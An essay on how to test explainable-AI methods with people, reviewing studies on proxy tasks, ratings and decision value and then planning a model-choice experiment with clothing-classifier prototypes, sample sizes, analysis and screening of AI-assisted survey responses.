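*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a measure of understanding predicts how well people make a real decision. The decision was whether fat made up at least a given percentage of the nutrients in a photographed meal. A simulated AI answered correctly 75% of the time and explained its answers either by showing four plates it had classed as similar or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised.

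One experiment used a proxy task, a simpler task that stands in for the real one: 183 people knew the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the other, 65 people saw the AI's answer and its explanation, then decided for themselves. Everyone saw both kinds of explanation.

| Result | Similar plates | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: correct | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI: preferred this version | 62% | 38% |
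| Deciding: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Deciding: preferred this version | 37% | 63% |

People who made the decision preferred the version that listed ingredients, although they caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with it. The prediction task did not reveal this difference, and most people doing that task preferred the version that showed similar plates. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that predicting an AI's answer forces people to study its explanation, while people making a decision can accept the answer without studying the explanation. In a smaller study, 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar plates. Talking through their reasoning may have made them pay more attention to the explanations.

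The results of the two experiments differ more on preference than on performance. Since the AI was wrong a quarter of the time, the accuracies in the table imply overall accuracies of about 74% with similar plates and 73% with ingredients (own calculation). The difference was not significant, so the proxy task led to the right conclusion about overall accuracy. Keeping the more popular version would mean a regret of about 1.5 percentage points. The 15-point gap matters if following a wrong answer is especially harmful. That gap is based on only three AI mistakes per person with each kind of explanation, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same design and got the same main results.

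The decision experiment also had groups without explanations. People who saw only the AI's answers were right 68% of the time, and people with no AI were right 46% of the time. Explanations thus improved decisions, but anyone who always copied the AI would have been right 75% of the time.

### Guessing a model's answers and changing them

Two tests of understanding can also give conflicting results. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) asked 173 Mechanical Turk workers to study models that label hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People are right only about 60% of the time on this task, so participants couldn't rely much on their own judgment. The more complex of the two models, a version of BERT, was 89.8% accurate.

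For each review, participants guessed the model's answer and then had up to three minutes to edit the text to make the model less confident. They couldn't change the experience the review described, but they could, for example, replace "My husband and I" with "We". The model's confidence changed on the screen as they typed. Some groups also saw explanations during practice, but nobody saw them for the test reviews.

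The most effective explanation came from a simpler model. Arora and colleagues collected BERT's answers to about 13,700 more reviews and trained the simpler model to imitate those answers by adding up a weight for each word. One group saw words highlighted according to these weights. A second group saw the same highlighting, plus lists of the 20 words most strongly associated with each answer.

| Explanation during practice | BERT's answer guessed correctly | Fall in confidence on test reviews, in points | Test answers reversed |
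|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 9.2 | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 | 13.6% |
| Weights from the simpler model | 60.5% | 14.9 | 21.3% |
| Weights and word lists | 55.7% | 23.6 | 31.6% |

No explanation significantly improved people's guesses of the model's answers, but people who had seen the word lists reversed the model's answer far more often than the group without explanations. A big improvement in their guesses is unlikely, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from −6.9 to 3.6 points. Knowing a few words that matter can be enough to lower the model's confidence, while guessing its answer requires weighing many words against each other.

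The evidence for the other model, which adds up word weights, is weaker. Arora and colleagues write that seeing the weights significantly helped people lower the model's confidence on test reviews, with $p<0.05$. But in their printed results, they give a gain of 2.9 points with an interval from −0.2 to 6.0, and mark it as significant only at the looser level of $p<0.1$.

Choosing a model may be more like editing a review than like guessing the model's answer. A person comparing checkpoints of a clothing model needs to know whether shirts and shoes share a prototype, but not how each checkpoint would handle every photograph. If so, a test of forward prediction could miss the knowledge that a good choice requires. This is a conjecture, because Arora and colleagues didn't ask anyone to choose between models.

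### When people rate the explanations

Ratings are the easiest measure to collect, but they can miss real differences in performance. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, used chess puzzles to compare useful explanations with empty ones. After a wrong move in practice, a program recommended the best move. One group saw no explanation, another saw an empty one such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third saw an actionable one such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". A fork is an attack on two pieces at once. Participants then solved up to five test puzzles without help, and scored

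$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{moves}\times\text{seconds}}}$$

on each. Average test scores were 0.129 with actionable explanations, 0.102 with empty ones and 0.110 with none. For a sense of scale, a correct two-move solution scores 0.129 if it takes 30 seconds and 0.102 if it takes 48 (own calculation). The difference between actionable and empty explanations was significant ($p=0.024$), while the difference between actionable explanations and none was not.

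These scores exclude attempts that were unfinished, took longer than five minutes or had more than ten mistakes. The exclusions removed about 44% of test attempts in each group (own calculation), so uneven exclusion rates probably don't explain the difference.

The benefit did not show up in the ratings. The three groups did not differ significantly in how they rated the program, the practice session or how well the explanations explained, though with about 30 people per group, this doesn't prove that the ratings were equal. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), another study of actionable and empty explanations, provides more direct evidence. People who saw actionable explanations were more accurate and earned higher bonuses, but their satisfaction with the program was statistically equivalent ($p=.048$).

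During practice, people who saw empty explanations scored significantly higher than people who saw none, but the benefit disappeared in the test. Measuring performance only while the explanations were on screen might have made the empty ones seem useful.

Other research shows a similar gap. In the *HIVE* studies, people overrated their own understanding. People who tried to identify a game agent's goal thought they understood a nearly useless explanation about as well as the best one. The literature review in *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) describes comparative work in which people's ratings of how explainable a system is correlated closely with their trust in it, but only modestly with their accuracy. A person could therefore feel confident in their choice of model after seeing prototypes without having chosen any better.

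### The value of an explanation for a decision

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, judge an explanation by how much it improves a stated decision. They define an ideal user who knows how often each piece of information goes with each state of the world, and who always takes the action with the best expected result. If $v$ is the information, $a$ an action, $s$ the true state and $u(a,s)$ the payoff, this user's average result is

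$$R_V=\mathbb{E}_v\Big[\max_a\,\mathbb{E}\big[u(a,s)\mid v\big]\Big]$$

An ideal user with no information about the case takes whichever action is best on average and gets $R_\varnothing$. An ideal user who knows everything about the input, $X$, gets $R_X$. The difference $R_X-R_\varnothing$ is the most that anyone could gain over the uninformed ideal user. An explanation can improve people's results by more than this only if, without it, they would do worse than that user. If the difference is small, there is little point in testing explanations for that decision.

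This upper limit is the same for every explanation. Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from the input and the model's output adds nothing for an ideal user who already has both. Real people may still benefit because they don't extract everything from the input by themselves. To compare explanations, the researchers calculate $R_Z-R_\varnothing$, the ideal user's gain from seeing only the explanation $Z$.

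They then ask what the explanation adds to what people already know. The ideal user sees the decisions that people made without the explanation, $A^H$, and the extra value of the explanation is $R_{A^H\cup Z}-R_{A^H}$. Finally, an experiment with people measures the behavioural value, which is how much their actual results change when they receive the explanation.

Another example with invented accuracies shows how to calculate these quantities for prototypes and an error plot. Suppose the most detailed checkpoint is 74% accurate on the user's groups. In half of all cases, the intermediate checkpoint merges only garments that belong together and is 82% accurate. In the other half, it merges garments from different groups and is 60% accurate. The error curve looks the same in both cases, so an ideal user who sees only the curve expects 71% from the intermediate checkpoint and chooses the detailed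 one. An ideal user who sees the prototypes can tell the cases apart and chooses the intermediate checkpoint only when it is more accurate, which gives an average of 78%. The prototypes therefore improve the user's average accuracy by 4 percentage points, while the error plot does not improve it.

People who would otherwise always choose the detailed checkpoint could gain all 4 points from the pictures, but people who already had a written list of the merged garments could gain nothing. The actual gain depends on how people use the pictures. If they chose the intermediate checkpoint every time because its short row of pictures looked neat, they would average 71%, which is worse than without the prototypes.

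The ideal user in this example knows how accurate each kind of checkpoint will be after fine-tuning. Real users don't, so they can choose badly even when a display contains the necessary information. The clothing experiment measured something close to the behavioural value, but it recorded how often users chose correctly instead of how accurate their chosen models were, and it compared the display with another display instead of with no display.

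Guo and colleagues applied their method to two earlier studies of people making decisions with an AI. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Highlights from LIME raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 13), but random highlights raised it by 7 (3 to 10). Much of the improvement may therefore have depended little on which words were highlighted. In the other study, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and explanations produced almost no improvement. The method could have predicted this, because the explanations added very little to the information already in people's own judgements.

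A third demonstration is closer to inspecting a model. The task was to use features from a sparse autoencoder to tell whether a language model had learned from toxic comments. Three features gave the ideal user nearly all the available information. But another language model, standing in for people, gained only 4 percentage points in accuracy from five features. This shows that information can go unused, but the demonstration didn't measure how much of it a person would use.

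To use the method, someone also has to specify the payoffs and collect enough data to estimate how often each explanation goes with each state. An ideal user could memorise every case from the detail in the images, so Guo and colleagues first sort the images into clusters. They also warn that the explanation that gives an ideal user the most information may not help people most.

### What comprehension tests are good for

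Tests of understanding take much less work to run than tests of choice. Researchers can score a prediction by running one model, but to score a choice they have to fine-tune every candidate and measure its accuracy on many labelled photographs. Each person can also answer many questions in a test of understanding. Arora and colleagues collected 30 guesses per participant, while each participant in the clothing study answered the main question once. Buçinca and colleagues accept that experiments with realistic tasks are expensive and could slow the development of new methods.

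Knowledge of a model is also useful for more than one task. Someone who knows that a checkpoint uses the same prototype for shirts and dresses can apply this to any grouping, whereas someone who chose correctly for one grouping may not do so for the next. But people don't always carry over what they learn. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), a study of counterfactual explanations, suggests that explanations can help people while they accompany a prediction, but that understanding transfers only to a limited extent afterwards. It also found that giving a range of values significantly improved people's understanding of a model, while a single value did not.

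Comprehension questions can also help show why people chose wrongly. Nine of the 20 people who saw the better clothing prototypes chose wrongly on the everyday grouping, and their answers don't show why. Some might have misread the pictures and needed a clearer display. Others might have read them correctly but chosen the most detailed checkpoint because they thought extra detail was harmless. They would have needed to know how few labels there were and why that matters. Still others might have understood the pictures but rejected the intermediate checkpoint because it merged dresses with tops. Asking which garments shared a prototype would have helped separate the people who misread the pictures from the rest.

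## How to design a test of model choice

Repeating the clothing experiment with more people would make its 55% figure more precise, but the figure would still apply only to one everyday grouping and a rule participants had just learned. A better version needs different questions and comparison groups as well as a bigger sample.

Researchers rarely test explanations with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a publications database, of which only 128 (0.7%) tested a method with people. The true share is probably higher, because they searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "human evaluation" and "user feedback", but not for "user study". They also mention an earlier review of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which about one in five included tests with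 users.

### Measuring the candidates

Before writing the survey, the researcher has to fine-tune the candidate checkpoints for every grouping and measure their accuracy, repeating this with different labelled photographs. If accuracy has a standard deviation of $s$ from one set of labelled photographs to the next, and each model gets $n$ trials, the difference between two models has a standard error of

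$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

Peng and colleagues ran ten trials per encoder. If $s$ were 10 percentage points, ten trials each would give a standard error of about 4.5 points on the difference between two checkpoints, which is too large to tell which of two similar ones is better. With 200 trials each, it would be 1 point. Using the same labelled photographs for every candidate in a trial should reduce the error further, because an unlucky set tends to lower all their scores.

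Participants also need to know how many labelled photographs the researcher will use for fine-tuning, because the best checkpoint depends on that number. Here the researcher uses two per group, and participants read this before they choose.

In half of the questions, the best candidate should beat the runner-up by about 3 points, and in the other half by at least 10. A study with only easy pairs can miss differences between displays, as the question-answering experiment by González and colleagues showed. When the candidates perform similarly, a wrong choice does little harm, so the researcher should report regret as well as choice accuracy. The researcher should also exclude the checkpoint with a single prototype, because it makes guessing easier.

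### Choosing the groupings

The improved version asks each person eight questions, each with four candidates. The most detailed candidate is the right answer to two of the questions, the second most detailed to another two, and so on. The researcher can arrange this because a training run produces many checkpoints, so each question can use a different four.

Participants shouldn't be able to guess the answer from how familiar a grouping sounds, either. At each level of detail, one of the two groupings is an everyday one and the other sounds odd. The table gives four examples with their expected answers, which the measurements have to confirm.

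| Grouping | How it sounds | Detail probably needed |
|---|---|---|
| Footwear / everything else | Everyday | Little |
| Footwear and bags / everything else | Odd | Little |
| Clothes for warm weather / clothes for cold weather | Everyday | A lot |
| T-shirt, trouser, sandal / pullover, dress, sneaker / the rest | Odd | A lot |

Always picking the same level of detail now scores 25%, the same as guessing, and so does picking one level for everyday groupings and another for odd ones. The researcher can write short programs to test other shortcuts on the draft questions, such as choosing the option with the fewest pictures that still has more pictures than there are categories. If a shortcut scores well above 25%, some questions need replacing.

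Eight groupings are still very few of the 115,975 ways to divide ten garments into groups. Arora and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by dividing their participants into five cohorts, each with different test reviews, so that their conclusions would not depend on a few reviews. For the clothes, a researcher could prepare 24 groupings in three sets of eight and give each participant one set.

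After each choice, participants rate their confidence from 1 to 5. This shows whether a display makes people more confident without making them more accurate. To help explain wrong choices, the survey also needs questions about what the models do, such as "Does this program use the same picture for shirts and dresses?" These should come after all eight choices, because people could learn from them what to look for. A final, separately scored question could include a planted flaw and let people reject every candidate.

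### What each group sees

A test of model choice does not need a control group that sees no explanations if the four checkpoints are labelled only A to D in random order. Participants in that group would choose correctly 25% of the time on average, whatever letters they prefer, so the results can be compared with chance instead. Kim and colleagues did this in their studies of bird classifiers because, without class names or explanations, participants would have had no relevant information.

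This group is more useful if its participants learn how the checkpoints rank from most to least detailed. Software can always work out this ranking from the reconstruction errors. The ranking lets people use what they know about clothes, and it avoids the word "error", which may have pushed people towards the most detailed checkpoint in the original study. The other groups get the same ranking plus one display.

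| Group | What it sees besides the order of detail | What the real prototypes' lead over this group would show |
|---|---|---|
| Order only | Nothing | The display helps |
| Shuffled prototypes | The right number of pictures, but the wrong ones | People use what the pictures show, not just how many there are |
| Written list | The number of prototypes and the garments that share one | The pictures add something to a plain description |
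| Real prototypes | The decoded pictures | |

To write the list, software can calculate how often two kinds of garment share a prototype. If $P(\zeta_j\mid k)$ is the probability that a photograph of garment $k$ gets prototype $\zeta_j$, then a random photograph of $k$ and a random photograph of $l$ get the same prototype with probability

$$S_{kl}=\sum_j P(\zeta_j\mid k)\,P(\zeta_j\mid l)$$

Suppose 90% of T-shirts and 80% of pullovers get the same prototype, and the rest get prototypes that the other garment never gets. Then $S$ is 0.72, and the list could include the sentence "This program usually treats T-shirts and pullovers as the same thing."

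For the shuffled display, software keeps each checkpoint's number of pictures but draws the pictures at random from all the candidates. A checkpoint that merges shirts with dresses might then appear with a clear picture of each. Some shuffles will by chance leave the same garments looking separate, so the researcher should check for these. The display misleads participants on purpose, so the researcher should tell them at the end. Shuffling also changes how blurred the pictures are, so comparing the shuffled group with the order-only group won't perfectly isolate the effect of counting.

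Sixt and colleagues tried to make their simple baseline strong. They gave every group the same number of pictures, so that no method had the advantage of showing more. They also ran a first study with 50 people to check that the baseline left room for improvement. Only 49% of the participants they kept noticed that the network relied on colour, while 86% noticed that it relied on the legs. If nearly everyone had noticed both, the experiment could not have shown that another explanation was better. Suh and colleagues found that some papers used baselines that were too weak, comparing a new method with explanations that contained grammatical errors or flawed logic.

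Another baseline, which needs no participants, is to have software choose among the same four candidates by testing them on a held-back label. The researcher can then compare the average accuracy of its choices with that of people's choices. Even with the best of the tested displays, people could still choose less accurately than the software.

### Between-subjects or within-subjects

If every participant saw all the displays, the study would need fewer people. Suppose $\rho$ is the correlation between a person's scores with two displays and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the scores. The variance of the difference between the two averages is

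$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\ \text{(between-subjects)}\qquad\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}\ \text{(within-subjects)}$$

where $n$ is the number of people who see each display. A between-subjects comparison with 96 people per display requires 192 people. With a correlation of 0.3, a within-subjects comparison would reach the same precision with about 67. Most of this saving comes from each person answering twice, and only the rest from comparing people with themselves.

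Carry-over is a problem when each participant sees more than one display. Someone who has just read that a program treats shirts and dresses as the same thing will look for merged garment types in the next set of pictures. Randomising the order spreads this effect over the displays, but removes it only if each display affects the other equally. Reading the written list first probably affects how people interpret the pictures more than the reverse.

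The improved study therefore varies the display between subjects and the groupings within subjects, as Peng and colleagues did. Everyone gets the questions in a random order, with the checkpoints in random positions and no feedback on their answers. A researcher with little money could switch each person's display halfway through, treat the first half as a between-subjects study, and use the second half to see how much people carry over from the first display.

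Sixt and colleagues used a between-subjects design to compare explanations and a within-subjects design to compare attributes, testing whether the same people found colour harder to notice than legs. Every participant could judge all the attributes without learning a new display.

### What to teach

Instead of the original rule about the fewest representations, fairer instructions teach the facts behind it and let people work out the answer. Participants would learn three things:

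- A picture stands for all the garments that the program treats as the same.
- The program can't separate garments that share a picture, however many labels it gets.
- When there are few labels, a program with many pictures may not learn which group each picture belongs to.

The examples should use other objects, such as kitchen utensils, and include one case where more detail is better and one where less is better. Similarly, the tutorial videos by Sixt and colleagues used idealised explanations with different biases from the ones participants had to find.

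A second version of the instructions leaves out the last fact, so it doesn't explain why extra detail can hurt. People who get this version still learn what the pictures mean and how many labels there will be. If they mostly choose the most detailed checkpoint and people who get the full instructions don't, a real tool would need to teach that fact as well as show the pictures.

Testing both versions of the instructions with all four displays would be expensive because it would take eight groups. Measuring whether teaching helps more with one display than with another also takes many people, because the researcher has to compare two differences, each with its own noise. Detecting a 20-point gap between two differences takes about twice as many people per group as detecting a 20-point gap between two groups, and it takes four groups instead of two. A cheaper plan is to teach all the facts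 to the four main groups and add two groups that get the shorter instructions, one with the real prototypes and one with the written list. This would measure the effect of teaching on those two displays, but it would detect a difference between the two effects only if that difference were large.

### How many people

Statistical power is the probability that a study finds a significant difference when a difference of a given size really exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. For two groups with true accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ and an average of $\bar p$, the normal approximation gives the number of people needed per group:

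$$n=\frac{\left(z_\alpha\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

For a significance level of 0.05, $z_\alpha$ is 1.96, and for 80% power, $z_\beta$ is 0.84. To tell 55% from 35%, the numerator is $(1.379+0.580)^2\approx 3.84$ and the denominator is $0.2^2=0.04$, so the study needs 96 people per group. Fisher's exact test is stricter and would need about 106 per group. The next table gives the group sizes for other gaps when each person answers one question (own calculation). The last column uses a significance level of 0.05 divided by 3 because the main plan compares the real prototypes with three other groups.

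| True accuracies | People per group, one comparison | People per group, three comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 55% and 10% | 16 | 22 |
| 55% and 35% | 96 | 129 |
| 55% and 45% | 392 | 523 |

The original groups of 20 were therefore big enough to detect the 45-point gap that Peng and colleagues found. But a stronger baseline would probably do much better than 10%. If it reached 35%, the gap would shrink to 20 points, and a study with groups of 20 would detect it only about one time in four. Any significant result would also exaggerate the gap, because groups that small need an observed gap of about 31 points to reach significance.

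Asking eight questions provides more information, but not eight times as much, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between answers is 0.2, eight answers from one person are worth

$$\frac{8}{1+7\times 0.2}\approx 3.3$$

answers from different people. With 130 people per group, the study could detect a gap of about 11 points on the 24 groupings it uses, even with three comparisons.

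A conclusion about groupings in general is less certain, because a display may help more with some groupings than with others. Suppose the benefit has a standard deviation of 15 points across groupings. This isn't extreme, since the benefit in the original study was 45 points for one grouping and 5 for each of the others. With a single grouping, the margin of error for the average benefit would be about 29 points even with an unlimited number of participants. With 8 groupings, it could fall to about 10 points, and with 24 to about 6. The study with 130 people per group could detect a gap of about 15 points for groupings in general (own calculation).

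The four main groups and the two groups with shorter instructions total 780 people. If the survey takes 15 minutes and pays $12 an hour, basic pay comes to $2,340, plus platform fees and bonuses. This is in line with spending on earlier studies. Kim and colleagues paid $70 for a study with 50 people. Arora and colleagues spent about $4,000 on 173 people who each worked for 90 minutes. Sixt and colleagues spent about £5,000, including their pilot studies and software licences. Kim and colleagues say the real obstacles are usually the time and expertise needed to design the study and build its interface.

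### How to analyse the answers

The main analysis has to account for the fact that some people are better at the task and some groupings are harder. A logistic mixed model does both. If $p_{ij}$ is the probability that person $i$ chooses correctly for grouping $j$, then

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=\beta_0+\beta_{d(i)}+u_i+v_j+w_{j,d(i)}$$

The left side is the log-odds, which can take any value, so the model never predicts a probability below 0 or above 1. On this scale, 35% is −0.62 and 55% is 0.20. The term $\beta_{d(i)}$ is the effect of the display that person $i$ sees, $u_i$ is the person's ability and $v_j$ is how easy the grouping is. The last term, $w_{j,d(i)}$, lets a display work better for some groupings than for others. Without it, the interval for the display's effect would leave out this variation and be too narrow for a claim about groupings beyond the 24 in the test.

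Published studies often include only some of these terms. Peng and colleagues' model had a term for each person but treated the three questions as fixed, which was reasonable because there were so few. Arora and colleagues' formula had a term for the cohort, and therefore for the set of reviews, but none for the individual participant.

Log-odds are hard to interpret, so the researcher should convert the results to percentage points and report an interval for each comparison and a separate result for each grouping. The researcher can analyse regret with a similar model that omits the logarithm. The researcher can claim that the written list and the pictures are practically equal only if the whole interval for the difference lies within limits chosen in advance, such as 10 points either way.

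Making three comparisons instead of one raises the chance of a false positive. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so each p-value has to be below 0.0167 to count as significant. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the last with 0.05, stopping at the first one that isn't below its threshold. With p-values of 0.012, 0.020 and 0.040, only the first result is significant under Bonferroni, but all three are under Holm. Sixt and colleagues used Bonferroni for their two planned comparisons and Holm's method for the comparisons of single attributes.

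They also preregistered their studies, which means they published their hypotheses, statistical tests and exclusion rules before collecting data. For the clothes, the preregistration should include the correct answer to each question and a rule for near-ties, such as counting any checkpoint within 1 point of the best as correct. A researcher who made these decisions after seeing participants' answers could change the result without meaning to.

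### Whom to recruit and whom to exclude

The main sample should consist of non-experts, so the survey has to include a question about participants' training in machine learning. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues found, 13 did not report the number of participants, and many gave no information about participants' expertise. Some relied on two or three specialists, and many recruited students to evaluate tools meant for people such as doctors or pilots.

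A separate sample of engineers, who know that extra detail requires more labels, would help to explain the lay results. If engineers choose well with the shorter instructions and lay people don't, lay people probably lack that knowledge. The comparison can't prove this, because researchers can't randomly assign people to be engineers, so the two groups will differ in other ways. Clothes don't work for studying subject expertise, since almost everyone knows them, but a researcher could ask birdwatchers and other people to choose between models trained on birds.

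Pay can give people a reason to think about their choices. Sixt and colleagues paid a bonus of £0.40 for each correct answer. For model choice, the bonus could instead depend on the chosen model's accuracy after fine-tuning, for example five cents for every percentage point above the average of the four candidates. A participant who chose a model slightly less accurate than the best one would then lose only a little of the bonus, just as a real user would lose only a little accuracy.

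Excluding participants after randomisation can bias the comparison between groups. Sixt and colleagues started with 80 completed responses per group and removed those with copied answers or signs of serious misunderstanding. They excluded 9 people from the baseline group, 18 from the counterfactual group and 21 from the group that saw concepts. A confusing explanation may cause misunderstanding, so removing confused people can make the explanation look better than it is. The concept group did badly even after these exclusions, but uneven exclusions could decide the result when groups perform similarly.

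It is safer to exclude people before they see a display. Arora and colleagues used a short recruitment task without explanations and rejected anyone who guessed the model's answer within five seconds, which is too little time to read a review. The clothing study could have participants watch the general instructions and answer questions about them, with one chance to try again, before assigning them a display at random. The main analysis would include everyone who was assigned a display, and a second analysis could leave out people who failed later checks.

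### Answers written by AI

Since chatbots became common, some participants have used them to answer surveys. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, gave 250 people a five-minute survey about drones in July and August 2025. They suspected a participant of using AI if the person admitted it, pasted text into every open question, or both copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm who had used AI, but misclassification is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Most of the Mechanical Turk experiments on explanations took place before chatbots were widely available, so they probably avoided this problem, but a replication there today might not.

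Other figures for Prolific are higher. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a survey from summer 2024 in which about a third of respondents said they used AI for open questions. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of Prolific participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. The 45% is best treated as an upper limit on AI use, because people also copy text to look up a word or check their grammar.

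These figures concern written answers, while choosing a checkpoint takes one click. A bigger danger for the clothing study is an AI agent that completes the whole survey. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish between people who use AI for help, agents that fill in a survey when given a link, and agents that maintain accounts on a recruitment platform by themselves. They argue that nobody has shown the last kind to be a substantial problem in practice. One of these researchers works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

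Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a preprint that supports this view. The researchers looked for responses that were probably not written by a human, and flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies but about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. Prolific funded the work and supplied the detection tool. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had built an AI agent that could complete surveys, objected that outsiders can't check the results because Prolific hasn't released the tool.

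The 16% and Xu and Malkin's 83.7% don't necessarily conflict, because a person who pastes in a chatbot's answer isn't an automated respondent. Both are reasons to avoid Mechanical Turk. The evidence suggests that most Prolific participants are real people, but much of it comes from researchers with ties to the company, and AI agents are improving quickly.

Some traditional checks still catch careless people. Xu and Malkin included a multiple-choice comprehension question that the chatbots they tested answered correctly. Only 67.4% of suspected AI users got it right, compared with 90.9% of other participants. The suspected AI users may have used AI for the written answers and clicked through the rest without reading.
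Screening for unusually fast responses would have missed them, because their median time was ten minutes, compared with six for other participants.

Blocking copy and paste did not solve the problem. On Mechanical Turk, 29.4% of the answers in that version of the survey were useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. It is better to allow pasting and record it. Xu and Malkin flagged none of the 50 Prolific participants they had asked not to use AI, compared with 4 of 50 without the request. The difference could easily be due to chance ($p\approx0.12$, own calculation), but the request is easy to add.

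The clothing study could use a video attention check to keep out AI agents. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) describes a test in which 98% of Prolific respondents passed such a check, compared with 17% of 240 runs by AI agents. The researcher should try current agents on the check just before the study, because one that stopped them a few months earlier may no longer work. A spoken tutorial could also screen out people who can't follow the instructions. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, an article from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an investigation in which some apparent bots turned out to be people with little English who fill in surveys for money.

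### Language models as stand-in participants

A researcher could also deliberately use language models, by asking them to play the participants. This would be cheap, and some results are encouraging. *Adaptive political surveys and GPT-4* cites a study in which language models reproduced people's survey answers about as accurately as those people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

Other evidence is less favourable. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes work that found a substantial mismatch between language models' opinions and those of American demographic groups. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group usually reduced the mismatch, but only modestly. *Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence*, a review, warns that simulated answers can vary less than real ones. It suggests that simulated answers may help researchers find bad questions before a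 pilot study, but can't replace human samples.

A further objection to using language models as participants in a test of model choice is that they have read a great deal about machine learning, including why a network with too much detail needs more labels. The study is meant to test whether people without this knowledge can choose well, and telling a language model to pretend it lacks the knowledge doesn't remove it. If a simulated participant chose correctly 80% of the time, we would still know little about whether lay people would do so 30% or 70% of the time.

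Language models could still help to prepare the survey. The researcher could first give a language model the instructions and groupings without any displays. If it often chose the right checkpoint, the wording might be giving away the answer. The researcher could then show it the real prototypes. If it still chose badly, the pictures might be too unclear to use, although people can sometimes see things in pictures that a model misses. The researcher would therefore have to check whether people can use the pictures in a small pilot before paying for 780 participants.
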